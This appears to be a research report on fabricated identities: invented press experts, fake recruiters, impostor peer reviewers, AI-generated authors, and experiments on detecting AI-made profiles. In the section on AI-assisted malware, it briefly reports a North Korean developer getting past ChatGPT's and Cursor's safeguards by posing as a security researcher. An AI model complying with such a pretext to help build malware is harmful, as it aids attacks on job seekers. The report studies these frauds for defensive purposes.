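Some publishers invent writers themselves. In 2025 the Belgian broadcaster VRT found that journalists on the Belgian websites of Elle and Marie Claire had AI-generated portraits and could not be found elsewhere. One, "Claire De Wilde", had written just under half of Marie Claire Belgique's articles that year, according to Tobitt. The publisher said it was running a test. Such writers mislead readers, but they don't show that false identities get past editors, because the editors had no application to check.

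### Quoted experts and the companies behind them

Companies have a commercial reason to invent experts. A journalist who needs a comment quickly can send a request through a service such as ResponseSource or Qwoted, which passes it to PR agencies and possible experts. If the journalist uses a reply, the expert's company gets a mention and perhaps a link to its website. Links from newspapers help a site rank higher in Google's results, so an invented gardener or psychologist can be worth money even if nobody pays for their advice.

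In *Virtual reality*, Waugh (2025) examined a science educator called "Rebecca Leigh" who had offered journalists comments on avocados, employee benefits and music streaming. Her portrait also appeared elsewhere under another name. Press Gazette asked her for a photograph with her hand in front of her face, which was difficult to produce with image generators, and she stopped replying. Academized, the essay-writing company that listed her, said the profile described a real writer but used a false name and photograph to protect the writer's anonymity.

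In the same investigation, Press Gazette raised doubts about Barbara Santini, a supposed London psychologist linked to a sex toy company. Many national newspapers and magazines had quoted her. She claimed an Oxford degree but was not on the professional registers that it checked. When Press Gazette asked for her credentials, someone using her name threatened legal action. Press Gazette did not say at the time that she was invented, but later concluded that she doesn't exist.

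By January 2026, Press Gazette had a list of more than 50 apparently invented experts who had featured over 1,000 times in the British press. *Named* (Waugh, 2026) reports that three related home-improvement companies accounted for more than 20 of them. These experts had no LinkedIn profiles and offered no way to book their services, although they supposedly made a living from them. No photograph online showed the gardener "Fiona Jenkins" in a garden, although *Press Gazette Reality Wars investigation recognised by Paul Foot Awards* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that she was quoted or mentioned 170 times in three years.

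Generated portraits and simple websites gave some of these people just enough online history to pass a quick search. The nutritionist "Kirsty Thomas" had a LinkedIn profile without a picture or employment history, and a company website showed her beside what looked like a three-foot banana. A detector rated the picture 99% likely to be AI-generated. Three PR agencies that sent doubtful stories to newspapers had seemingly unfinished websites with identical designs. The repetition was obvious when Press Gazette compared the sites, but a reporter who looked at only one might have thought it belonged to a small firm.

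*Faces of fakery* (Waugh and Ponsford, 2026) is the best attempt to measure the problem. It examined 250 recent articles that quoted experts, 50 from each of five British newspapers. In 24 articles (9.6%), the experts did not exist, could not be traced or were not named. The share of articles with invented experts is lower than 9.6% if some of the untraceable or unnamed experts were real. The figure also can't be applied to journalism in general, because Press Gazette chose newspapers that had published such experts before and searched for phrases such as "expert warns", which are common in articles based on press releases.

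The investigation also shows that invented experts can be hard to distinguish from real ones. Waugh and Ponsford noted that a photograph of Jessica Leoni, a relationships expert for a dating website, also appeared under the names of porn actresses. The company replied that it had not supplied the photograph and that she had 14 years of experience in the business, and Press Gazette removed her from its list of questionable experts. In contrast, a travel company admitted that its much-quoted writer Jessie Chambers was not a real person. It called her a "representative voice" for the knowledge of its staff.

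AI probably matters most here because it lets people produce replies with so little effort. A consumer editor at the Sun told Press Gazette that one PR contact often sent three or more finished comments within an hour, on almost any subject. Pressflow, another service that connects journalists with experts, had 37 new applicants in a couple of hours after a colleague shared a link, and it rejected 25 of them over doubts about their authenticity. A few operators could have submitted all 25, so the rejections don't show that two-thirds of experts on such services are fake.

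Qwoted now warns journalists about suspiciously fast or AI-written answers, and Yahoo News requires writers to submit LinkedIn and website links for each new interviewee. The link requirement is a weak check, since "Kirsty Thomas" had both. Invented experts have continued to appear, and in July 2026 Press Gazette reported three more in *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* (Waugh, 2026).

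In September it identified "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", the subject of *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (Waugh, 2026). News outlets had quoted her more than 30 times in recent months, on subjects including retirement and the best wall colour for a calm dog. She supposedly practised art therapy in Cyprus and advised a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits. Qwoted removed her profile after her details proved false.

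### Fake recruiters and the Contagious Interview campaign

Fake recruiters deceive job seekers instead of employers. A North Korean campaign that security companies call Contagious Interview has targeted software developers since at least 2022. An operator poses as a recruiter and asks the developer to run a software project as part of a technical interview. The project secretly installs malware that steals passwords and lets the operator control the developer's computer.

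Developers expect coding tests, so a request to complete one seems normal. Reading the code before running it gives only partial protection, because the operators often spread the harmful code across several files and download the malware from elsewhere when the project runs. The operators most often target people looking for work in cryptocurrency, finance and property.

GitLab, which also uncovered the North Korean personas described earlier, banned 131 accounts in 2025 for distributing these projects. That figure includes only the accounts it detected on its own platform. In October 2025, someone posing as the chief technology officer of a new cryptocurrency organisation appealed against a ban and asked why it had been imposed. GitLab suspected that the operator wanted to learn how it detected such accounts, so it gave no information. It also banned the next account opened under the same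 persona.

One operator kept a list of more than 1,000 people and noted that 209 had replied and 88 had run a malicious project. Such records of how often the approach works are rare.

| Stage | People recorded | Share of the list | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | more than 1,000 | 100% | – |
| Replied | 209 | up to 21% | up to 21% |
| Ran the project | 88 | up to 9% | 42% |

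These rates are far higher than that of the North Korean applicants Nisos monitored, who got about one job offer per 2,200 applications. The rates measure different things, but a large gap is plausible because a fake recruiter needs just one job seeker to run one program, while a fake applicant has to satisfy several people who are choosing among candidates.

A single operator's list is still weak evidence about the whole campaign. The operator may have been unusually successful or have chosen people who were likely to reply. The operator also wrote the notes and may have exaggerated the results. Some people on the list may not have been contacted, in which case the reply rate among those contacted was higher. Running the project doesn't prove that the operator stole anything.

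Across the whole campaign, the group has infected at least 30,000 devices in more than 100 countries, according to security agencies in Japan, the United States, Australia and Germany cited in *Freelance tech pros beware* (Woollacott, 2026). It has taken money or login details from over 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets, for a total of $10.7 million. That averages about $1,500 a wallet, though some owners may have lost only their login details. North Korea has long denied involvement in cybercrime.

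GitLab has direct evidence that AI was used to develop the malware, but less evidence about its use by the recruiters. In September 2025 a North Korean developer used ChatGPT and the AI coding tool Cursor to refine a program that disguises malware, testing whether AI could detect what was hidden. The developer avoided the models' safeguards by posing as a security researcher. GitLab has not seen the refined version in use, and it describes the campaign as unusual for how much work people do by hand. The operators may well also use language models to write the recruiters' messages, but GitLab's evidence doesn't show that they do.

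### Scams that use real job advertisements

Ordinary criminals can borrow a real employer's identity instead of inventing one. When The Markup advertised the engineering job that drew so many suspicious applications, scammers copied the advertisement. They created an email address similar to the news site's and sent jobseekers technical tests with the site's logo and a link to the real advertisement. People who completed the test received a contract signed in the chief executive's name, then a request for financial details, supposedly so that they could be paid.

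Losowsky thinks AI would make such scams easy to run on a large scale. His guess is reasonable, but he has no evidence that these scammers used AI, and a person could copy a logo and write a contract without it.

Official loss figures also don't separate scams that used AI from the rest. The US Federal Trade Commission, the country's consumer protection agency, reported that losses to job and employment-agency scams rose from $90 million in 2020 to $501 million in 2024. These totals cover many kinds of fraud, including "task scams", in which victims do simple online jobs and then have to deposit money before they can withdraw their supposed earnings. The totals include only what victims reported, so actual losses were probably higher.

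### Intelligence services that pose as recruiters

Intelligence services use false job offers to find people with access to information. In April 2021 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 British people over five years. In October 2023 its head, Ken McCallum, said that Chinese agents alone had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. Both figures count approaches, so they don't measure how many people replied or disclosed information. The approaches reported in 2021 happened before ChatGPT was released, so contact on this scale didn't depend on today's language models.

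In November 2025, MI5 warned members of Parliament and their staff about two LinkedIn profiles in the names of Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen. It said these supposed headhunters were working for China's Ministry of State Security to collect information and build long-term relationships. The Chinese embassy in London called the accusation "pure fabrication and malicious slander". Intelligence agencies rarely publish the evidence behind such alerts, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

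An American prosecution provides firmer evidence. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in July 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of China. He had set up a fake consulting company and advertised jobs at it in 2018. The US Justice Department said he received more than 400 résumés, 90% of them from American military and government staff with security clearances. He passed résumés of interest to Chinese intelligence and also paid people he met online to write reports. A consultancy is a useful cover because consultants often pay for specialist knowledge, and the first report a target writes may contain nothing secret. Yeo did this before convincing AI-written messages were widely available.

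Iranian operators have used fake recruitment for counterintelligence. In August 2024 Mandiant described more than 35 fake recruitment websites, many of which offered Persian speakers jobs connected with Israel. Applicants gave their addresses and career histories. Mandiant concluded that the operators worked for the Iranian government and wanted to identify people willing to help its enemies, especially Israel. Iran generally denies accusations of cyber-espionage. The operation dated back to at least 2017, so it too began without generative AI, and any later use of AI to write the sites is only presumed.

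## False identities on academic platforms

Peer reviewers, the researchers who judge whether a paper deserves publication, usually work for free, so there are no payment details to expose an impostor, as there were at some magazines. Lloyd explains in *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers* (2026) that the online systems of journals and conferences kept the editorial offices' practice of trusting people to be who they said they were. Until fairly recently, few people had much to gain by submitting or reviewing papers under a false name.

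### How conferences recruit and assign reviewers

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences. The large AI conferences accept roughly 15–25% of papers and may receive tens of thousands at a single deadline. They need a similar number of reviewers and have to assign them within days. Many recruit through open online forms that ask for an affiliation, links to earlier publications and an email address. The organisers check that someone with those publications is qualified, then write to the address on the form, which may not belong to the person who wrote them.

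*Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024), a report from STM, the international association of scientific, technical and medical publishers, found that most publishers require little more than a working email address from authors, reviewers and editorial board members.

Conference software then matches reviewers to papers. It often combines reviewers' bids for the papers they want with a score for how closely each paper resembles their own work. Some venues, including the computer vision conference CVPR, have dropped bidding because colluding researchers used it to get each other's papers. The similarity scores can be manipulated too. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024), in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, tested a widely used scoring program on data from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Reviewers who initially ranked 101st for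 a paper rose to the top five 41% of the time when they removed all but their most similar publication from their profiles, and about 92% of the time when the paper's author also adjusted its abstract. An impostor could gain a further advantage by impersonating someone whose work already resembles the impostor's own paper.

### The 94 false reviewers on OpenReview

*Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes researchers who used false identities to review their own papers. The evidence comes from OpenReview, a nonprofit platform that manages peer review for more than 2,000 conferences and workshops. Its staff investigated several AI conferences between February and April 2024 and again in April 2025, and found 94 false profiles of reviewers and meta-reviewers (who oversee other reviewers).

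A dishonest researcher would sign up as a reviewer in another researcher's name, using that person's affiliation and publications but an email address the impostor controlled. The organisers checked the publications and approved the profile. The impostor then bid to review their own paper, or adjusted the false profile or the paper's text so that the software would match them. If they were assigned the paper, they reviewed it favourably. Some people ran several false profiles to improve their chances, and others reviewed a partner's paper in exchange for a favour. Many conferences also reuse the previous year's list of reviewers, so an undetected impostor could be invited back automatically.

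OpenReview had sent a confirmation link to each of the 94 email addresses, and someone had clicked every one. Ninety-two of the addresses were at reputable universities, and the other two used the domains of defunct institutions. In many cases the impostor had access to a real university account and created an alias (an extra address for the same account) that resembled the name of somebody else at the university. The address therefore matched the affiliation on the profile.

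The "AI" in the paper's title refers to the conferences' subject. Shah and colleagues don't attribute the profiles to generative AI, and the scheme hardly requires it, because the profiles mostly used stolen identities with real careers and publications.

Andrew McCallum, an author of the study and the creator of OpenReview, called 94 "a relatively small number" among thousands of legitimate reviewers, according to Retraction Watch's *University email addresses no longer effective bulwark against fake peer review* (2025). But most conference papers have three to six reviewers, so one impostor may write up to a third of a paper's reviews. Shah and colleagues don't report how many of the 94 reviewed the papers they targeted, or whether those papers were accepted.

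The total may also be well above 94, because bids alone are a poor guide to who is cheating. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) added simulated colluders to two sets of bids in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*. Even when ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the best detection program picked out a group that overlapped only 31% with the real one. OpenReview's investigation suggests that false accounts are easier to create on review platforms than Jecmen and colleagues thought. They had suggested that colluders might mostly use their own names because such accounts are hard to create.

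### Proposed remedies and their drawbacks

Shah and colleagues reject mandatory university email addresses as a solution and recommend several other measures, some of which OpenReview has adopted. One involves ORCID, a service that gives researchers a permanent number linked to their publications. The table includes some drawbacks they mention and others that follow from how the scheme works.

| Measure | Drawback |
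|---|---|
| Require a university email address | Many genuine reviewers don't have one or prefer not to use it, and 92 of the 94 impostors had one |
| Check that a reviewer's earlier papers came from the same email address or account | Researchers change addresses, and newcomers to a platform have no earlier papers there |
| Have reviewers log in through ORCID and match their earlier papers | Computer science publishers would first have to use ORCID more widely |
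| Ask an established researcher to vouch for a new reviewer | Colluders can vouch for each other unless they face penalties too |
| Look closely at profiles created just before a deadline | Honest volunteers sign up then as well, and impostors can sign up earlier |
| Make profiles public so that other researchers can spot impostors | The real researcher may never look |
| Compare internet addresses and browser details | Colleagues may share a network, and an impostor can disguise a connection |
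| Search for duplicate profiles | Two real researchers may have the same name |
| Make the assignment of papers harder to manipulate, for example by adding randomness | Some papers will get less suitable reviewers |
| Have universities monitor aliases and investigate reports of identity theft | Conferences would depend on the diligence of every university |

The check on earlier papers looks the most useful against this scheme, because an impostor would have to take over the real researcher's account, which is harder than creating a similar address. Universities could also do a lot, because they can see who created an alias. Shah and colleagues write that a university should be suspicious if someone who isn't Alan Turing creates an address in Turing's name.

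### Authors with AI-generated names

The evidence that AI is involved is stronger for invented authors than for reviewers. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that language models keep giving fictional experts the same names. The study gave each model 30 prompts of each type, such as a request for a short biography of a made-up marine biologist. One version of Claude used "Elena Vasquez" in 66% of its answers about a single expert, and Google's Gemini used "Aris Thorne" in 93%. The study then looked for such names on academic sites.

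Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo, a free research repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, for the names of two journals that have no publisher record. They found 1,655 papers attributed to these journals. The uploaders claimed that the papers dated from 2020 to 2023, but registration records show that 99% of their DOIs, the permanent identifiers for publications, were created in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although the search had used only the journals' names.

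The false dates and the burst of uploads are strong evidence of mass fabrication, but the evidence that a model chose the authors' names is weaker. Vasquez appears on fewer than 5% of the papers, and in the tests the models didn't favour any of the other most common names. Brzozowski and Chung also acknowledge that some of the names they treat as invented may belong to real researchers. As of May 2026, the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had not indexed any of these papers, so they had probably not improved anyone's reputation much.

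Some invented authors are credited on papers. "Elara Voss", a name that OpenAI's models favour, has a paper in a journal that appears on a well-known list of predatory journals, which typically publish almost anything for a fee. The paper gives her a false affiliation with Germany's Max Planck research institutes. One profile on ResearchGate, a site where researchers share their work, lists 35 papers on subjects from oil refining to radiography. Elena Vasquez is a co-author of at least three. None of the 35 has been cited. The profile's owner confirmed an email address at a Nigerian university, so the owner may well be a real person.

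Brzozowski and Chung also found invented academics on websites that look institutional. One site, ThoughtForge, presents Vasquez as a logician from MIT and shows a portrait of her with a quill floating above her desk. Such a page could reassure an editor who looked her up. But Brzozowski and Chung don't connect any of these pages to a job or reviewer application, and some may just be filler on commercial sites.

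### Generated papers that inflate citation counts

Real academics can also benefit from invented authors. Universities often judge researchers by their h-index, the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. Someone with ten papers cited nine times each has an h-index of 9. One new paper that cites all ten raises it to 10. Google Scholar, which calculates the h-index automatically, counts citations in papers that nobody has reviewed.

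Al-Sinani and Mitchell (2025), in *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation*, noticed a group of thin, repetitive papers about AI and computer security on ResearchGate, many dated February 2025. The first author was typically a person they couldn't trace, and the second was an active member of the site. The papers cited many of the same people, and one academic's Google Scholar figures changed significantly as a result. Al-Sinani and Mitchell stress that this person may have benefited by accident. They inferred that the papers were written by AI because of their style, repeated phrases and lack of any research. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive.

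They then tested the method by having ChatGPT write a paper and uploading it under invented names, with a note on the title page saying that AI had generated it. ResearchGate required at least one author to match an existing profile, so they added an invented author with the same surname as the uploader. Within 24 hours, the citation counts of the suspect papers that the uploaded paper cited had risen. They tried this only once and did not follow the effects for long, but the test showed that the method can work.

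A paper on ResearchGate can also make a doubtful reference look real. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) traced one such reference in a conference paper to an unfinished manuscript with empty figures on the site. The profile that uploaded it did so on the day of the conference's submission deadline and has since added 40 similar papers.

Some journals publish AI-generated papers under the names of real researchers without their knowledge. In *False authorship*, Spinellis (2025) investigated a journal that had published such a paper under his name. According to JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, the paper had attracted three citations within months. Spinellis found that papers falsely attributed to unsuspecting scholars were the largest group in the journal, and that genuine papers were a minority. An AI detector rated some of the papers as up to 100% generated. Detectors make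 mistakes, but scholars can confirm whether they wrote a paper. University of Lausanne's *The Threat of AI-Generated Fake Research Papers* describes a professor there who found fake papers under her name on Google Scholar.

### An invented scholar invited to review

There is less evidence that AI is used to create false reviewer profiles. STM reported in 2024 that paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent research papers, create identities that look trustworthy even under careful scrutiny. It expected AI to make this easier but gave no example of a mill using AI to invent a reviewer.

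The best evidence that an AI-made scholar could get that far is *Project Rachel*, a demonstration by Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025). They created a scholar called Rachel So, an anagram of "e-scholar", and used AI to write more than ten papers in her name. They posted the papers on an ordinary website, where Google Scholar indexed them, and gave her a Google Scholar profile. Her first paper appeared in March 2025. In August, a Swedish student cited her in a bachelor's thesis, and the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited her to review a manuscript. Monperrus and colleagues declined the invitation.

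Rachel So's papers stated that she was an AI scientist, but her Google Scholar profile didn't. The editor apparently didn't know, and Monperrus and colleagues chose not to tell the journal while the experiment continued. A careful reader of any of her papers would have found out, so this deception was easier to detect than a real fraud. This is also just one invitation, and we don't know what checks the journal would have made if she had accepted. Still, an invented person with no institutional affiliation received an invitation after only five months.

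### Automated submissions to conferences

Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*, warn that someone could use AI to flood a conference with worthless papers to improve their good papers' chances of acceptance. Conferences tend to accept a similar share of papers each year. A conference that accepts 25% would accept one of four genuine papers. If an attacker added eight fake papers and the conference kept to 25%, it would accept three of the twelve, probably all genuine. In general, if a conference accepts a fixed share *a* of papers and reviewers reject all the fakes, the acceptance rate for genuine papers becomes *a* × (1 + fake papers ÷ genuine papers).

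Shan and colleagues tested part of the process once. Their software registered an account on OpenReview and submitted an AI-written paper, which they quickly removed. The rest of the process is a prediction, and they don't claim that anyone has carried out such an attack.

The incentive to submit fake papers looks weak at a large conference. Shan and colleagues count over 30,000 submissions to NeurIPS in 2025. To raise the acceptance rate for genuine papers from 25% to 30%, an attacker would need about 6,000 fakes, which would cost about $20,000 at their upper estimate of $3.33 a paper. But everyone else's chances would improve too, and an attacker with ten genuine papers could expect only half an extra acceptance. The organisers would probably also notice 6,000 extra papers. Shan and colleagues respond that the attacker could target a small subfield, or use the false accounts to review competitors'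 papers harshly. The second is more worrying, because a few false reviewers could do damage without thousands of fake papers.

Shan and colleagues report, as an early sign of the threat, that an AI detector's average score for rejected or withdrawn NeurIPS papers rose from 0.11 in 2022 to 0.48 in 2025. The average for accepted papers rose almost as much, from 0.12 to 0.44. These increases fit a general rise in the use of AI for writing and are not evidence of false identities.

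Proposed remedies include limiting how many papers each verified person can submit, or charging a fee, as the AI conference IJCAI did in 2026. A fee would discourage mass submissions but also deter researchers with little funding. Conferences could instead decide in advance roughly how many papers to accept. Doing so would remove the incentive without any identity checks, although conferences might have to reject good papers in a strong year.

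Shan and colleagues appear to have cited an invented scholar, Rachel So. Their source for the claim that about 20% of researchers do over 90% of peer review is a 2025 paper by "R. So" that has the same title as one of Rachel So's.

### ORCID and publishers' plans for checking identity

An ORCID number is weak evidence of who someone is. Shah and colleagues note that ORCID does not verify personal identities or prevent duplicate accounts. *AICID* (2026), a proposal for separate identifiers for AI systems, adds that AI identities have already obtained identifiers from systems designed for people.

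ORCID's trust markers are more useful. They mark entries, such as a job or a published paper, that a university, funder or publisher has supplied or confirmed. Researchers can enter other claims themselves. A dishonest organisation could confirm something false, but ORCID would know which one did it and could end its membership.

STM distinguishes between knowing who someone is and knowing that they are a genuine researcher. If an editor can establish only one, STM prefers the first because it at least makes the person accountable. By contrast, the OpenReview impostors had impressive records but no proof that the records were theirs.

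STM also asked 12 publishers which kinds of false identity they saw most often when they investigated fraud. Invented addresses on free email services came first, and stolen university addresses came eighth out of ten. STM concluded that requiring proof of an institutional identity could be a good defence. However, STM had asked the publishers for educated guesses, and the OpenReview cases suggest that impostors can adapt by getting university addresses.

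In March 2025 the association STM proposed a framework for stricter identity checks. *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing* recommends that journals match their checks to the risk and offer several ways to pass, including university logins and ORCID trust markers. Publishers can also check official documents, but STM worries that this would be intrusive and put researchers off. It also thinks some researchers may move to journals with fewer checks, which gives each journal a reason to wait for the others.

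Relatively little had changed by April 2026, according to Lloyd, a member of the STM group whose company sells identity services. Most editorial systems still accepted personal email addresses and rarely checked users' identities. Lloyd recommends starting with small steps, such as regularly confirming email addresses, encouraging the use of institutional ones and checking affiliations. Paper mills need identities in bulk, so even a small extra cost for each could make their business unprofitable. These steps would do less against the OpenReview impostors, who had confirmed university addresses and wanted only a favourable review.

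Systems that store more information about reviewers can also leak more. ICLR (2026), a major AI conference, reported that a malicious user had exploited OpenReview to collect and release the identities of authors and reviewers for a large share of its submissions. The organisers immediately began to receive reports of threats, harassment and attempts at collusion. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) proposes that a consortium verify researchers privately and let them use a consistent pseudonym in public. The pseudonym would protect reviewers from the authors they criticise, but only if the consortium kept its records secure.

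### Vouching on arXiv and researchers without university addresses

arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before peer review, has begun to rely more on vouching. An email address at a reputable institution used to be enough for a first submission. Since 21 January 2026, newcomers have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, Library Learning Space (2026) reports. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, called the change an attempt to reduce fraudulent submissions. The Next Web describes it as a measure against accounts that people create solely to post AI-generated papers.

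arXiv has also introduced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output they evidently haven't checked. After the ban, they can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. A banned author could try to return under another name, but the endorsement rule should make that harder. It is a weaker defence against someone who impersonates an established scientist, because the endorser may recognise the name and vouch for the wrong person.

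Endorsement can help researchers who have no university email address but know people in the field. Getting endorsed is much harder for those who have neither the address nor the contacts. According to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page, authors in mathematics can get automatic endorsement only if they have an institutional email address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted. An independent mathematician without such an address must therefore find someone to vouch for them, even if they have co-authored a paper.

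STM warns that strict rules could exclude independent scholars, citizen scientists and researchers at small institutions. Some researchers with university posts also use personal email addresses because they move between employers. Lloyd wants all of them to have an equivalent way to prove who they are. It is unclear how many people stricter rules would exclude. In 2024, STM said research was still under way into how many lacked an institutional email address or login.

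## Experiments on whether people can spot a fabricated applicant

Court files, tracked personas and press investigations all leave out the fakes that nobody noticed. Experimenters choose which items are fake, so they can count the ones people miss. In a typical experiment, participants see real and AI-generated texts, faces or videos and say which are which. If half the items are fake, random guessing will get about 50% right.

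Most of these experiments test whether people can recognize AI-made items, not whether they can spot an applicant with a false identity. An honest applicant may send a letter that ChatGPT wrote, and an impostor may write one without AI under a stolen name. The results mainly help in judging how much an employer can learn from how an application looks before anyone checks its facts.

### Written applications

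Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments with 4,600 participants. Participants read self-descriptions for professional, dating and holiday-rental profiles, some taken from real sites and the others written by language models. In the three main experiments, they identified the source correctly only 50–52% of the time. Accuracy changed little when the researchers paid participants for correct answers about dating profiles (51.6%) or told them immediately after each professional profile whether they were right (51.2%).

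Participants agreed with one another slightly more often than they would have by chance, so their guesses weren't random. They shared some wrong ideas about how AI writes. They were more likely to attribute a text with grammatical mistakes to AI, although such texts were 15% less likely to be AI-generated. They also associated long words and unusual word pairs with AI, but these were more common in the human texts. Mentions of family and the use of "I" made a text seem human, but both were just as common in the AI texts.

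Nonsense and repetition did help identify AI-written texts. Jakesch and colleagues had another 1,300 people mark texts as nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without asking them who wrote the texts. Labelling a text as AI-written if at least a third of its readers found it nonsensical or repetitive gave the right answer 58.8% of the time. Readers could therefore see some useful evidence, but they mixed it with misleading evidence when judging whether AI had written a text.

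Jakesch and colleagues then trained software to predict which texts people would think were human-written, and used it to select AI-generated texts likely to pass. New participants judged the selected texts to be human-written 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for texts that people had written. For professional profiles, the rate for selected texts was 71%. An applicant who chose the most convincing of several AI-generated drafts might get some of the same benefit.

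The models in these experiments predate ChatGPT. Newer models write less nonsense, so the signs that helped then are probably less useful now. PsyPost (2023) reports an early test with ChatGPT that used letters recommending a candidate for promotion. Participants could tell whether a person or ChatGPT had written a letter 59.4% of the time, and those with long experience of reviewing such letters did little better than the others.

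The best test with recruiters as judges is *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues. In spring 2024, they had Dutch university students write cover letters for jobs at four large companies. Half the students could use ChatGPT, and the others worked on computers that blocked it. The researchers then hired 401 people who work in human resources, mostly in Britain, and gave each five letters from a set of 12. One group had to pick out the letters written with ChatGPT and got 49% right.

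Recruiters who felt sure of their ability to detect AI were no better at it than the rest. Younger recruiters were more confident than older ones but no more accurate. If the three groups in the experiment were about the same size, the 49% is based on more than 600 judgments, so it is unlikely that these recruiters did much better than chance. But they saw only 12 letters, all for the same job, and the letters came from ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model. The recruiters also received the same fee whether they were right or wrong. And every letter came from a real student, so the experiment tested whether recruiters could recognise AI's help, not an invented person.

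Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, used much newer models. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model, Gemma 3, rewrite six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020. In results from November 2026, 214 regular LinkedIn users made 856 judgments, of which 49.1% were right, 37.7% were wrong and the rest were "don't know". Excluding the "don't know" answers, accuracy was 56.5%.

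Each person saw three rewritten posts and only one original, so someone who called every post AI-written would have scored 75%, and comparing either figure with 50% is misleading. A more informative comparison is that people identified 43% of the rewritten posts as AI but also suspected 22% of the originals. Joos and colleagues conclude that readers can't reliably detect the rewriting, which is fair, since readers missed more than half of it. But they suspected rewritten posts about twice as often as originals, so they weren't just guessing. With only six original posts, one or two unusual ones could account for much of that difference.

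Asking the models not to sound like AI didn't help. Readers spotted 44.6% of those posts, compared with 38.7% when the models were only asked to refine the text. One of Anthropic's simulated examples of North Korean use was a request for a career summary without AI vocabulary, and this result suggests such requests may not achieve much. In another version, the models had to add an idea the writer had never had. Readers spotted these posts more often than the ones that were only refined, but on average rated them as more trustworthy. Joos and colleagues had removed the writers' names, so readers couldn't check the additions, which put them in much the same position as a recruiter who reads a résumé without checking it.

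### Faces and profiles

Experiments on faces usually mix photographs of real people with generated portraits. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) used portraits from StyleGAN2, then one of the best image generators, and took its real faces from the collection of photographs the generator had learned from. This made the two sets as similar as possible, so participants had to look for faults in the faces themselves.

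*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combines 36 studies of still faces with 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1%, slightly better than chance. People did better on real faces than on generated ones, so they tended to accept faces as real. Accuracy reached 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve detection. Results varied widely between studies, so the 56.1% average is a poor predictor of accuracy on any particular set of pictures.

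A recruiter normally sees the portrait as part of a profile, and can notice whether it fits the rest. Mink, Luo and colleagues tested this in *DeepPhish* in the early 2020s, with 286 people recruited online. The participants imagined they were project managers at a company that had just merged with another, and decided whether to accept LinkedIn requests from supposed new colleagues. Some profiles used real photographs and text adapted from real résumés. Others had a deliberate fault typical of AI at the time, such as a distorted portrait, a face too young for the career, or a biography that contradicted the job history.

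Participants accepted about 90% of the LinkedIn requests from profiles without a fault. They still accepted 43% of the requests from faulty profiles in the conditions that made them most suspicious, and 56–85% in the others. The generated text came from GPT-2, which is far weaker than today's models. Current tools make fewer such mistakes, so a generated profile would probably be accepted more often now than the faulty ones were. Accepting a LinkedIn request commits a person to almost nothing, so these percentages don't estimate how many employers would hire the applicant.

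Participants who had learned beforehand which faults to look for treated a distorted portrait as clear proof of a fake, but often excused odd writing because a real person might write badly. Participants without this training often concentrated on parts of the profile where AI was least likely to make mistakes. However, the training also led some people to call authentic profiles fake.

In *It's Trying Too Hard to Look Real*, Mink, Wei and colleagues (2024) later studied who attracts such false accusations. They asked 695 people to act as moderators and pick out the computer-generated profiles from a selection of LinkedIn profiles. All the profiles belonged to real people, so every pick was a false positive. Because the task encouraged participants to accuse somebody, the experiment can't show how often moderators make this mistake in ordinary work.

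When participants saw only a name and a picture, the race and gender of the person in the profile affected their verdicts, as did whether they shared that race and gender. These biases were smaller when participants could also read the person's self-description. Many participants relied on stereotypes to explain their decisions. They also disagreed about signs such as typing errors, which some took as evidence of an artificial profile and others as evidence of a real one. An employer who rejects applicants because their portraits look wrong could therefore turn away honest people, and do so more often for some groups than for others.

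Suspicion can also do harm without a formal accusation. Joos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which readers trusted Airbnb hosts less when a label said they had used an AI writing assistant, even though people had written the profiles themselves. A larger experiment with misinformation found no significant effect from an AI label, so it is uncertain how much such labels reduce trust.

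### Voices and recorded video

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) gives the broadest estimate of how accurately people detect deepfakes, 55.54%. It combines results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. The estimate covers text, pictures, sound and video, so the separate result for video, 57.31%, is more relevant to video interviews.

| What participants judged | Results combined | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
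|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.08% | 38.23–83.18% |
| Images | 18 | 53.16% | 42.12–64.64% |
| Text | 15 | 52.00% | 37.42–65.88% |
| Video | 26 | 57.31% | 47.80–66.57% |
| All types | 67 | 55.54% | 48.87–62.10% |

Every interval includes 50%, so people may be guessing, although the true average for video could be as high as two-thirds. Individual studies vary even more. Mink and colleagues mention one in which 95 people detected fewer than 26% of the deepfake videos.

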